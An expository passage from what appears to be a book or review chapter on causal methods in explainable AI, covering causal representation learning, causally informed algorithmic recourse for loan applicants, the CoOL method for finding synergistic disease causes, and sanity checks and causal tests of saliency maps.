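where X is the picture, the S's are the hidden causal variables, and G is the unknown process that turns them into pixels. One design for a solution has three stages. An encoder compresses the picture into a few numbers, which serve as the noise terms of a structural causal model. The structural equations turn these into causal variables, and a decoder draws the picture from them. Training adjusts all three stages until the drawing matches the original.

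A perfect drawing doesn't prove that the variables are right. Suppose the pictures show a lamp and a ball. Let S₁ be the lamp's brightness and S₂ the ball's position, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of each other. Now define

R₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2
R₂ = (S₁ − S₂)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. They contain the same information as S₁ and S₂, so a decoder could draw every picture from them equally well. But R₁ mixes brightness and position, so it would not be useful in an explanation. Infinitely many other mixtures would serve the decoder just as well, and more pictures taken under the same conditions would not rule any of them out.

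Pairs of pictures from before and after a change can help an algorithm find the causal description. If someone turns up the lamp by one unit and leaves the ball alone, S₁ changes and S₂ does not, while R₁ and R₂ both change by 0.71. According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the description in which fewer numbers change is more likely to be the causal one, so the algorithm can look for that description. It will fail if the lamp and the ball always change together.

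*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys proofs that several kinds of data can be enough. Some proofs use pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention. Others use unpaired data from many interventions, or time series with information about which variable someone changed. Each proof needs further assumptions, such as linear effects among the hidden variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the amount of data required, showing that a number of interventions that grows only logarithmically can be enough, even if each intervention changes several variables and nobody knows which.

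These theorems rarely guarantee recovery of the exact variables. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) states that exact recovery is typically unattainable and that the remaining ambiguity depends on the available interventions. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual standard of success, which is that each learned number must correspond to one true variable, though the numbers may come in any order and on any scale. A weaker standard requires only that groups of learned numbers correspond to groups of true variables. Under either standard, the learned numbers are unlabelled, so someone still has to work out what they represent.

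In practice, the methods often fail to meet even these standards. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested methods representing the main approaches on a controlled optical experiment, where they knew the true causes because they had set them. None of the methods consistently recovered the causes. Most also failed on a simpler, simulated version of the experiment, so messy real-world measurements were not the only reason.

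*CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, provides similar evidence. On a scale where 1 means that each learned number matches one true variable, every method averaged below 0.6. One method, contrastive learning, averaged 0.43 on this scale but 0.97 on a measure of whether the learned numbers recover the true variables as a group. It had captured nearly all the information without separating the variables. This is good enough for many predictions, but an explanation needs the separate variables. The comparison puts the methods at a disadvantage, since contrastive learning was never meant to separate individual variables and the data did not always meet the methods' assumptions, though real photographs may not meet them either.

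The same doubt applies to the features that researchers extract from neural networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that such features can be interpretable without being unique. People may be able to name each feature even when a different set of features would describe the network equally well.

### Advice that counts the consequences

Loan applications are a good example of what causal models can add to an explanation, because their variables already have names. For a rejected applicant, a counterfactual explanation identifies a nearby input that the model would have accepted. Algorithmic recourse goes further and recommends what the applicant should do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that good recommendations require a causal model, because changing one thing about a person's life often changes others.

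In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her score is $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If she changes only one input, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

But people who earn more also save more. Suppose savings follow the equation

savings := 0.3 × salary + U

where U is a personal term. For this applicant, U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her new score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, exactly enough. If she followed the first piece of advice and found a job that paid $100,000, she would have $32,500 in savings and a score of 262,500, far more than she needed.

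The model's weights, 1 for salary and 5 for savings, correctly describe what happens when someone edits one field on the form. If the applicant's salary actually rises, each extra dollar adds 2.5 points, with 1 coming directly from salary and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 coming through savings. An extra dollar of savings still adds 5, because saving more doesn't raise her salary.

Attribution scores don't show her how big a raise she needs either. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, the average salary is $100,000 and average savings are $30,000, so the average score is 250,000. Her marginal Shapley values are −25,000 for salary and −25,000 for savings. Her causal Shapley values, which take account of the link between the two features, are −43,750 for salary and −6,250 for savings, because her savings are low for the population but a little high for someone on her salary.

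Whether she should ask for a raise depends on how effort is measured. In dollars, saving another $5,000 looks easier than earning another $10,000. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the population, and by this measure the extra savings take about twice as much effort as the raise. An applicant whose family would lend her $5,000 might reasonably disagree. She could also both borrow money and save part of her salary.

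Ignoring consequences can also make advice too weak. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. Someone who ignored the effect of income on spending would advise raising income by 0.5. But if the applicant spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, and if she spends four fifths of it, she needs a raise of 2.5. If she spends all of it, no raise is enough.

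Karimi and colleagues prove that advice taken straight from a counterfactual explanation generally produces the intended result only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. They also prove that the best action under their causal method never takes more effort than a successful action taken straight from a counterfactual explanation. This second result is unsurprising, because their method can choose from every action the simpler method allows, as well as others.

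Karimi and colleagues tested their method on German credit records with four features: gender, age, loan size and repayment time. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The simpler method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 rejected applicants, the simpler method's advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. But Karimi and colleagues chose the causal graph themselves, fitted its equations by linear regression and used the same equations to find the better advice, so the reduction in effort depends on how accurate those equations are.

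Changing the lender's decision is also different from making the applicant more likely to repay. Schölkopf describes a credit model that uses a person's debt and address. Paying off debt and moving to a richer neighbourhood may raise the score equally, but probably only paying off debt makes someone a better risk. A recourse method that models only the links between the inputs could recommend the move, repeating the breeder's problem with gene B. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) therefore also includes each action's effect on the real outcome. It still assumes that someone can supply the structural causal model.

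### Recourse when nobody knows the equations

The advice to seek a salary of $85,000 depends on the equation for savings. If salary and savings are correlated only because older people tend to have more of both, a raise would leave this applicant's savings at $25,000, and she would be rejected again with a score of 210,000. The simpler advice, a salary of $100,000, would still have worked. Ignoring the consequences of a change is safer than wrongly assuming them when they would help the applicant, but more dangerous when they would hurt her, as with spending.

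Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera name this dependence on the true causal model as the main limitation of their approach. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result for a particular person without knowing the true equations, which even unlimited experiments may not reveal.

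A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose people's savings are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, both among those who stay in their job and among those who change it. Changing jobs might affect no one's savings, or it might reverse everyone's position in that range, so that a person who would have had $1,000 ends up with $9,000. A randomised experiment would find the same spread in both groups either way, but a person with $1,000 deciding whether to change jobs would need different advice in each case.

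The paper offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. Both require the causal graph and assume that there are no hidden confounders. The first considers many possible equations at once, weighted by how well they fit the data, and assumes that the noise is Gaussian and simply adds to each equation. The result is a range of possible outcomes for the applicant instead of a single one. If h is the model's output and approval requires 0.5, the method looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

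E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ · √Var[h]

The term on the right is a safety margin. A larger γ gives safer advice that asks more of the applicant.

The second method estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in everything the action can't affect, rather than predicting what will happen to the applicant. Because this average effect concerns interventions, the middle level of Pearl's ladder, estimating it requires no assumptions about the form of the equations.

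Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated loan market with seven variables, where they knew the true equations and so could check whether the advice worked. With a linear lending model, advice based on a single set of linear equations succeeded for only 19% of applicants. Averaging over many equations raised this to 100% and required an average effort of 18.0, compared with 15.8 for advice based on the true equations. The method based on similar people succeeded for 94%, with an average effort of 23.7. But the damage from wrong equations varied greatly with the lending model. When the lender used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, advice based on the linear equations succeeded 94% of the time.

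These tests assumed that the causal graph was right. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, drop that assumption and look for actions that would work under every graph that fits the data. In their mortgage example, the data are consistent with either savings reducing debt or debt preventing saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because the result doesn't depend on which affects which.

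Such an action may not exist when many graphs fit. In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues found an action that seemed to work under every graph for 341 of 1,000 rejected applicants, and it actually worked for 251. When they also allowed actions that failed under some of the graphs, they could advise 436 applicants, but the advice worked for only 184. The success rate fell from 74% to 42%. In this simulation, at least, a lender would have done better to tell more applicants that it had no reliable advice for them.

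Plečko and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the equations are known exactly. Recourse takes time, and a person's hidden circumstances can change in the meantime. A student who fails an exam and then attends office hours will sit the second exam with the same ability but a different amount of sleep and stress. A counterfactual holds all three fixed. The loan applicant's personal term of $2,500 might reflect a habit of thrift or a one-off gift that she has since spent. If it was a gift, a salary of $85,000 would bring her savings to only $25,500 and her score to 212,500, and she would need a salary of $90,000 instead.

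Because people apply more than once, though, a lender can see the same person before and after a change. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues had ruled out such evidence, arguing that no one can observe a counterfactual. Plečko and colleagues use this evidence to estimate how closely a person's second result follows the first. In the job-changer example, following individuals would soon show whether a move leaves their savings unchanged or reverses their positions, provided their other circumstances stay much the same. A lender that kept such records could learn which of its advice works.

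## Causes of Outcome Learning: Rieckmann and colleagues' method

Algorithmic recourse starts from an action, such as getting a raise, and predicts its effects. Epidemiologists often have to reason in the other direction, from an illness to its cause, which is often a combination of factors.

*Causes of Outcome Learning* (Rieckmann, Dworzynski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called CoOL, which looks for the most common combinations of exposures that might have caused a health outcome. An exposure here is any factor that might matter to health, such as a drug, a job or being a man. One of the paper's sample questions is which household and environmental exposures in the first six weeks of life lead to deaths among small children in Guinea-Bissau.

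Causes of Outcome Learning uses a feature attribution method, LRP, as one step of a causal study. Most of the team were epidemiologists and statisticians, but one member, Wojciech Samek, helped develop LRP.

### Causes that work together

A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a disease. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described the idea in 1976, and textbooks draw each sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are its components. If one component is missing, that cause does not produce the disease, although another sufficient cause still might. Some components are usually unknown, so a person with all the known ones may stay healthy.

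Exposures act in synergy when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. *XAI in Epidemiology*, a later poster by the same group, illustrates this with the risk of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos alone adds 0.56 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.11%, and smoking alone adds 0.84. If the effects added up, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a risk of 0.11 + 0.56 + 0.84 = 1.51%. Their actual risk is 2.99 points higher.

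Whether this counts as synergy depends on the scale. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1, and smoking multiplies an unexposed person's risk by 8.6. If these factors multiplied, people with both exposures would have a risk of about 5.8%, more than the actual 4.50%. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, report the argument that decisions about health call for adding rather than multiplying, because the harm or benefit of a decision depends on how many cases it causes or prevents. By the figures in the table, keeping asbestos away from 100,000 smokers would prevent 3,550 cases, compared with 560 for 100,000 non-smokers. CoOL therefore works on the additive scale.

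The amount of synergy also varies from study to study. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) pooled 17 studies and found that asbestos alone multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.70, smoking alone by 5.65, and both together by 8.70. The excess over 1 is 7.70 for both together, while the separate excesses add up to 0.70 + 4.65 = 5.35, a ratio of 1.44. Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, describe a study of insulation workers in which the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects among men without asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but far larger than the sum among men who had it.

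Rieckmann and colleagues use a neural network to search for combinations of exposures that act in synergy. The standard method is a regression with one term for every combination, which means 2,048 terms for 11 yes-or-no exposures. Such a model needs a lot of data, and its results are hard to read because each exposure appears in half of the terms.

### Choosing the exposures

Before any calculation, researchers use what they already know to draw a causal graph of the exposures and the outcome. The graph helps them decide which exposures to include. They want actionable exposures, such as a drug that patients could stop taking, and contextual factors, such as sex, that describe who is at risk. They also need to include any confounders of the exposures and the outcome.

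Researchers using the method may have to leave out factors that lie between an actionable exposure and the disease. Suppose a lack of money leads to a poor diet, which leads to illness. A network that has both as inputs can predict illness from diet alone, so the method may attribute none of the risk to the lack of money, although giving people money would help. Rieckmann and colleagues warn that too much attention to the causes closest to a disease could distract from changes in society and, at worst, stigmatise people without helping them.

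After this choice, the calculation doesn't use the arrows between exposures. If two teams include the same exposures but disagree about whether diet affects income or income affects diet, they will get the same numbers from the same data and differ only in how they interpret them. With causal Shapley values, however, reversing one arrow can change the scores.

### A network that can only add risk

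In the second phase, the researchers give every category its own input, which is 1 if it applies to a person and 0 if it doesn't. Drug A therefore has two inputs, one for taking it and one for not taking it. A network with a single hidden layer then estimates each person's risk:

P(Y = 1 | X) = R_b + Σⱼ max(0, Σᵢ βᵢⱼXᵢ + αⱼ)

with βᵢⱼ ≥ 0, αⱼ ≤ 0 and R_b ≥ 0.

Each hidden neuron j is meant to correspond to a sufficient cause. It sums the weights βᵢⱼ of a person's exposures, adds αⱼ, which is zero or negative and so acts as a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. One exposure may not be enough to exceed the threshold, so a neuron can respond to a combination of exposures without responding to each one alone. The baseline risk R_b is the same for everyone and covers all unmeasured causes that are assumed to affect the whole population.

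Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between each person's predicted risk and their actual outcome, coded as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to fit noise. The researchers set aside part of the data to check the results.

Because the weights can't be negative, an exposure can raise the predicted risk but never lower it. If a drug protects people, the network has to represent this as a risk of not taking it. The network can still represent an exposure that has opposite effects in different people, whereas earlier models of synergy usually assume that an exposure acts in the same direction on everyone. For example, a drug that harms men and protects women would appear as two risky combinations, "man who takes it" and "woman who doesn't".

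Rieckmann and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. Negative contributions to a risk would be difficult to interpret, and they could create false groups when the researchers later sort people by their contributions. All the contributions feed into the same outcome, which makes it a collider. As with the two genes among plants of one height, mixing positive and negative contributions could produce inverse correlations between unrelated exposures.

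In a December 2020 preprint, Rieckmann and colleagues called for future research into how much collider bias a neural network introduces. In the published article, they argue that the network shouldn't introduce more than standard methods do, because it includes all the causes of its hidden neurons. It does so by construction, but the real sufficient causes that the neurons represent nearly always have unknown components.

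Because of this restriction, the method may overlook antagonism, where exposures weaken each other's effects. Suppose two exposures each add 10 points to the risk, but having both also adds only 10. The network can't subtract the extra 10 points, so it would have to describe the pattern as three separate combinations (the first exposure alone, the second alone, and both), and a reader might not recognise them as one phenomenon.

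### Dividing the risk and grouping people

Next, LRP divides each person's predicted risk among the exposures. It takes the baseline off first, then shares out the rest among the hidden neurons in proportion to their outputs Sⱼ, and finally divides each neuron's share among the exposures that fed it:

R_total = P(Y = 1 | X) − R_b
Rⱼ = R_total · Sⱼ / Σₖ Sₖ
Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · Xᵢβᵢⱼ / Σₕ Xₕβₕⱼ

The method assigns no risk to the thresholds, so the baseline and the contributions Rᵢ sum to the predicted risk. No contribution is negative, because every signal in the network is positive or zero.

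The researchers then group people whose contributions are similar. They measure the distance between two people by adding up the absolute differences between their contributions. A clustering algorithm called Ward's method then repeatedly merges the most similar groups. A tree diagram of the mergers helps the researchers decide how many groups to keep. For each group, they report its size, its average risk and the exposures that contributed most.

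### An example with two drugs

Rieckmann and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated population of 10,000 healthy people, half of them men. A fifth of the population takes drug A and a fifth takes drug B, independently of each other and of sex. Everyone has a 5% baseline risk of developing an atopic disease, such as asthma, within ten years. Drug A adds 15 percentage points to that risk for men only, and drug B adds the same amount for women only.

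Studying one factor at a time would be misleading with these data. Men and women both have an average risk of 8%, so sex seems not to matter. People who take drug A have an average risk of 14%, compared with 6.5% for those who don't. This 7.5-point difference is the average of a 15-point difference for men and no difference for women.

With ten hidden neurons, CoOL found three groups. One had the baseline risk of 5%. The other two, men on drug A and women on drug B, each made up about 10% of the population and had a risk of nearly 20%. The predicted risks tend to be slightly low because of the penalty on large weights.

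To show how much a group matters for public health, the researchers calculate its excess fraction, the share of all cases that exceed what the baseline risk would produce:

excess fraction = share of the population × (risk in the group − baseline risk) / overall risk

The overall risk here is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08, so men on drug A have an excess fraction of 0.10 × 0.15 / 0.08, or about 19%. In a population of 10,000, we expect 800 cases, of which 150 come from drug A in men and 150 from drug B in women. If the combination causes the disease and the exposures never prevent it, stopping drug A in men would avoid about 19% of all cases.

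Grouping people by how much each exposure contributes to their risk, rather than by the exposures themselves, keeps irrelevant exposures from affecting the groups. For example, some men on drug A also take drug B, which has no effect on men. If the network has learned this, drug B contributes nothing to their risk, and they are grouped with the other men on drug A.

### Why a contribution is not an effect

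The contributions within a group must be interpreted more carefully. Suppose, as an idealisation, that one hidden neuron has weights of 0.15 for both "man" and "drug A", and α = −0.15. For a man on the drug, it outputs 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.15. For a man who doesn't take the drug, or a woman who does, it outputs 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Adding the baseline of 0.05 gives exactly the right risks.

LRP divides the 15 extra percentage points of risk in proportion to the weights, so being a man and taking drug A get 7.5 points each. But without the drug, the man's risk would be 5%, so removing the drug removes all 15 points, twice as many as LRP assigned to it.

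Rieckmann and colleagues warn that the contributions can't be read directly as counterfactual effects. In their preprint, they add that when two causes act only in synergy, removing either one prevents the whole effect, so the contributions underestimate the effect of each cause. The same problem would arise with smoking and asbestos. If we divide the 2.99 points of synergy equally, smoking gets 0.84 + 1.495 = 2.335 of the 4.39 points above the baseline, and asbestos gets the remaining 2.055. But a smoker exposed to asbestos would have had a risk 3.83 points lower without smoking, or 3.55 points lower without asbestos. These effects sum to 7.38 points because each includes the whole synergy. Klebe and colleagues, who write about compensation for workers with lung cancer, argue that the synergistic part "cannot be apportioned back" to the individual carcinogens.

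The data also don't determine an even split. If the weight for drug A is 0.45 and α is −0.45, the neuron still passes on 0.15 for men on the drug and 0 for everyone else, so every prediction stays the same. But LRP now gives 11.25 points to the drug and 3.75 to being a man. The even split comes from the penalty on large weights, which favours the smaller pair. With an untreated woman as the baseline, Shapley values would give 7.5 points each in both versions, because they depend only on the network's outputs. But they would understate the effect of removing the drug as much as the even split does.

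The baseline risk has a similar weakness. Everyone in the simulation is either a man or a woman, so a network could set the baseline to zero and give 5 points to each sex without changing any prediction. The penalty on weights discourages this, and training starts with the baseline at the average risk. Rieckmann and colleagues treat a baseline of exactly zero, a baseline above the average risk, or a predicted risk above 100% as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

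LRP doesn't provide the average effect of removing an exposure, but the preprint describes how to estimate it from the network by changing that input and comparing the predicted risks. If the causal assumptions hold, switching off drug A for the men who take it gives the correct effect of 15 points. The excess fraction doesn't depend on how LRP divides the difference between the group's risk and the baseline, because it is calculated from those two values alone.

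Rieckmann and colleagues nevertheless preferred LRP to methods that change the inputs, because those methods estimate what would happen if one factor were different, whereas CoOL is meant to identify what might have caused an outcome that has already occurred. But LRP doesn't identify those causes either. For example, among men on drug A, 15 of every 20 cases would not have occurred without the drug, provided it never prevents the disease, while the LRP contributions would suggest 7.5. LRP is useful here for finding people whose risk has a similar source, but the researchers then have to estimate the effects separately.

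### What the causal claims rest on

The decomposition in CoOL is thus an ordinary feature attribution, and Rieckmann and colleagues describe the approach as supervised clustering based on such a method. Researchers apply causal reasoning before and after the decomposition. Beforehand, they use a graph to choose the exposures and make sure each exposure came before the outcome. They can adjust for calendar time, since an exposure and a diagnosis may both become more common over the years for unrelated reasons. They can also give extra weight to people who resemble those who dropped out of the study. Afterwards, they test the hypotheses on new data, if possible in a randomised trial.

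Rieckmann and colleagues have published an R package, also called CoOL, that covers only the computational phase of the method. Someone who ran it on data like the plant data without carrying out the other phases could easily conclude that gene B makes the plants tall.

The method also differs from most explainable AI in its purpose, which is, in Montavon's terms, to understand the disease rather than to audit the model. Nobody uses the network to diagnose or treat patients, so there is no deployed system to make transparent. Rieckmann and colleagues point out that a network that distinguishes cases from non-cases poorly across a whole population may still reveal an important cause in a small part of it.

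Even a correct description of the data leaves several explanations open. Rieckmann and colleagues list seven causal structures that can make two exposures, A and B, appear together in a high-risk group:

| Structure | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Interaction | A and B raise the risk together, like smoking and asbestos. |
| Clustered causes | Poverty leads to both damp housing and a poor diet, which harm health separately. |
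| Mediation | A causes B, as when a lack of money leads to a poor diet. |
| Confounding | A hidden illness causes A, B and the outcome. |
| M-bias | B is a common effect of two hidden factors, one of which also affects A and the other the outcome, and the researchers select people by B. |
| Selection bias | The study includes only hospital patients, and A, B and the outcome all make a hospital stay more likely. |
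| Dependent measurement error | People who report more of everything in a questionnaire report more of A, B and the outcome. |

A check for synergy helps to narrow these down, because only an interaction and some kinds of measurement error make the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. CoOL compares an exposure's contribution in the group with its contribution when all the other inputs are zero. In the idealised network, drug A contributes 7.5 points for a man who takes it and 0 on its own. Setting all the other inputs to zero describes someone who is neither a man nor a woman, so this is another calculation on an impossible input. Rieckmann and colleagues therefore recommend confirming any synergy with a formal analysis on the data they set aside. Turning a measurement into a yes-or-no exposure can also create the appearance of synergy, because people labelled as having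 both high blood pressure and another risk factor may be the ones with the highest blood pressure.

Their first application to real data shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. They used an American cohort of 7,539 people under 50. Researchers examined these people in 1971–75 and followed them until 1992, by which time 739 had died. The exposures were sex, age, blood pressure and body mass index. Using CoOL, they found that among men in their forties with high blood pressure, the thinner ones were more likely to die. The pattern appeared both in the half of the data used for training and in the other half.

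The second half is good evidence against chance, but it can't rule out confounding, because a random half of the same cohort has the same confounders. Rieckmann and colleagues suggest one possible confounder, an undetected chronic illness that could make a man thin and also kill him. Smoking, which tends to lower weight, is another candidate and was not among the four exposures. They also cite another study as having reported the finding, but it was about patients with heart failure, so it offers limited support for a claim about the general population. They chose only a few exposures for the sake of teaching and present the result as a reason for further research.

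### A harder test in Guinea-Bissau

Rieckmann, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) reported the most informative application so far in *Discovering Subgroups of Children With High Mortality in Urban Guinea-Bissau*. They looked for groups of children in the capital, Bissau, who were at high risk of dying between the ages of six weeks and three years. They had usable records for 21,005 children. They searched for patterns among children born from 2003 to 2011 and tested them on those born from 2012 to 2016. This is a harder test than splitting the records at random, because a pattern has to hold despite changes in health care and living conditions. Overall mortality fell from 5.2% to 2.9% between the two periods.

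CoOL found four high-risk groups large enough to report. The table compares each with all other children, after adjusting for other factors. The numbers of children are weighted to account for families who moved away.

| Group | Children born 2003–2011 | Extra deaths per 100, earlier births | Extra deaths per 100, later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins born in the rainy season | 315 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
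| Children of polygamous families born in the dry season | 1,770 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Boys in the "other" ethnic category whose mothers had no prenatal consultations | 61 | Too few to estimate | Too few to estimate |
| Fula or Mandinga children born in the dry season whose mothers were not in the surveillance system | 124 | 1.0 | Too few to estimate |

The result for twins shows why the later data matter. Among the earlier births, being a twin and being born in the rainy season seemed to act in strong synergy, adding 6.8 deaths per 100 beyond the sum of their separate effects. Among the later births, the synergy was −5.3 deaths per 100, meaning that the combined effect was smaller than that sum. The original finding may have been due to chance, or care for high-risk children may have improved.

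The group of children whose mothers were not in the surveillance system had almost disappeared by the later period. Until 2013, a separate team registered the mothers, but after that, whoever registered a child in a new family also registered the mother. The group may therefore have existed partly because of how the project kept its records, a factor that no causal graph of child health would have included.

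Only the finding about polygamous families reappeared in the later group. Its estimated size hardly changed, but with 720 children the estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. Combining both periods gives 1.7 extra deaths per 100, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.9. This combined estimate is less convincing than it looks because it includes the data that suggested the hypothesis.

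The researchers then looked for a mechanism. The extra risk was present only in households with other children under three. Some mothers travel to the countryside for the cashew harvest late in the dry season. Babies born around then may get less breast milk, and therefore fewer antibodies, while their mothers divide their attention between the harvest and several small children. The researchers propose interviewing families and studying causes of death to test this explanation. A list of single risk factors would be unlikely to prompt these questions.

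The single factors mattered more for policy, though. If the associations are causal, the combination of polygamy and dry season accounts for 3.3% of all deaths. Ordinary regressions in the same study attributed 19.4% to low maternal education and 30.0% to having several small children in a household.

### Other ways to find vulnerable groups

Few researchers outside the original group seem to have used CoOL. By mid-2026, the University of Copenhagen's page for the article by Rieckmann and colleagues listed nine Scopus citations, so the method's performance on other people's data remains largely untested.

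Epidemiologists more often use methods that start with a single exposure and look for the people it affects most. *An overview of modern machine learning methods for effect measure modification analyses* (2025) explains several such methods that combine many decision trees, and applies them to the effect of drought on children's growth. It cautions that no such method can find every characteristic that makes people vulnerable, so expert knowledge is still necessary. *Unveiling Population Heterogeneity in Health Risks Posed by Environmental Hazards* (2025) uses a neural network to score each person's vulnerability to one hazard, then includes that score in an ordinary regression.

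Other researchers measure synergy directly. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* (La Torre and D'Urso, 2026) extends Rothman's index of synergy from two factors to any number. This method requires no neural network, but the researcher must name the factors. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* (2026) looks for synergy among risk factors for a type of nerve pain, using a version of SHAP that scores pairs of features. It states that the results should only generate hypotheses, as Rieckmann and colleagues also say of CoOL.

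In the simulation with two drugs, a method that begins with one exposure would not discover that drug A harms only men unless someone already suspected drug A. CoOL does not require that suspicion. But a researcher who studies one drug can look for that drug's confounders, such as the illness for which doctors prescribe it, while CoOL has to account for the confounders of every exposure at once. A set of inputs that is right for estimating the effect of one exposure can be wrong for another. In the example of money and diet, a researcher interested in the effect of diet should include money as a possible confounder, while one interested in the total effect of money should leave diet out.

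## Testing explanations by intervening

The researchers in Guinea-Bissau could test their hypotheses only on later births, because they could not repeat a childhood with one thing changed. A trained model is much easier to experiment on, since anyone with full access can change its inputs or weights, or retrain it with different settings, and see what happens. Researchers can therefore use interventions to check explanations as well as to produce them. The cut-and-paste experiment with the horse pictures checked one heatmap in this way, and other researchers have tested whole explanation methods.

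### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether destroying what a network has learned changes its saliency maps. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the maps can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned.

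Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient method but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, and its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

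Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A bird's outline was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel's own value, which keeps the image visible whatever the network computes. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily accept an explanation of a network whose learned weights had been replaced with random values.

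Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image network. But passing it proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass too. The test also compares a working network with a broken one, but people who rely on explanations mostly deal with working networks.

### Training settings as treatments

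*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) compared working networks with one another. Schölkopf, a co-author, works more broadly on models that are themselves causal, but this study applied a causal test to ordinary networks.

They set it up like a medical trial. The treatments are hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the spread of the initial random weights. There are two outcomes for each picture x, the network's prediction Y and the saliency map E that explains it. The effects of choosing setting h instead of h′ are

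effect on the prediction: Y_h(x) − Y_h′(x)
effect on the explanation: E_h(x) − E_h′(x)

An engineer can train a network with and without a change to its settings and compare the outcomes, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Doing this thousands of times takes a lot of computing, so Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks for each of four sets of pictures: everyday photographs (CIFAR10), house numbers, handwritten digits and clothes. The collection's creators had drawn the settings at random, which makes confounding unlikely.

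A prediction is a list of ten probabilities and a saliency map is a grid of pixels, so the two differences aren't directly comparable. Karimi and colleagues turned each into a single number with a similarity function k:

size of effect = k(Y_h, Y_h) − 2k(Y_h, Y_h′) + k(Y_h′, Y_h′), with k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

Since k is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones, the result runs from 0 to almost 2. The same formula works for the maps. They then checked whether the settings that changed the predictions most also changed the explanations most.

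The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture), Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. For comparison, they included an "identity" explanation, which repeats the prediction. It is useless to a reader, but the interventions' effects on it correlate perfectly with their effects on the prediction, so it marks the top of the scale. The researchers sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy, from the worst fifth to the best 1%.

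For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the two effects rose with accuracy, as one would hope, but it was never much above 0.5. Grad-CAM did worse, although it had passed the sanity checks.

A correlation could also arise because the settings influence the prediction and the map separately. To find out how much of the influence runs through the prediction, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed each map as an explanation of the wrong prediction. Any correlation that remains must come from somewhere else, so

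influence through the prediction ≈ correlation with true predictions − correlation with shuffled predictions

All four methods scored below the identity explanation on this measure. The gap grew with the network's accuracy, so it was widest for the networks an engineer would be most likely to deploy. With SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the settings influenced the map mostly without going through the prediction.

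Even the top 1% of networks classified only 50% to 57% of the everyday photographs correctly. Every network had the same three-layer design with 4,970 weights, and larger networks may behave differently. Karimi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

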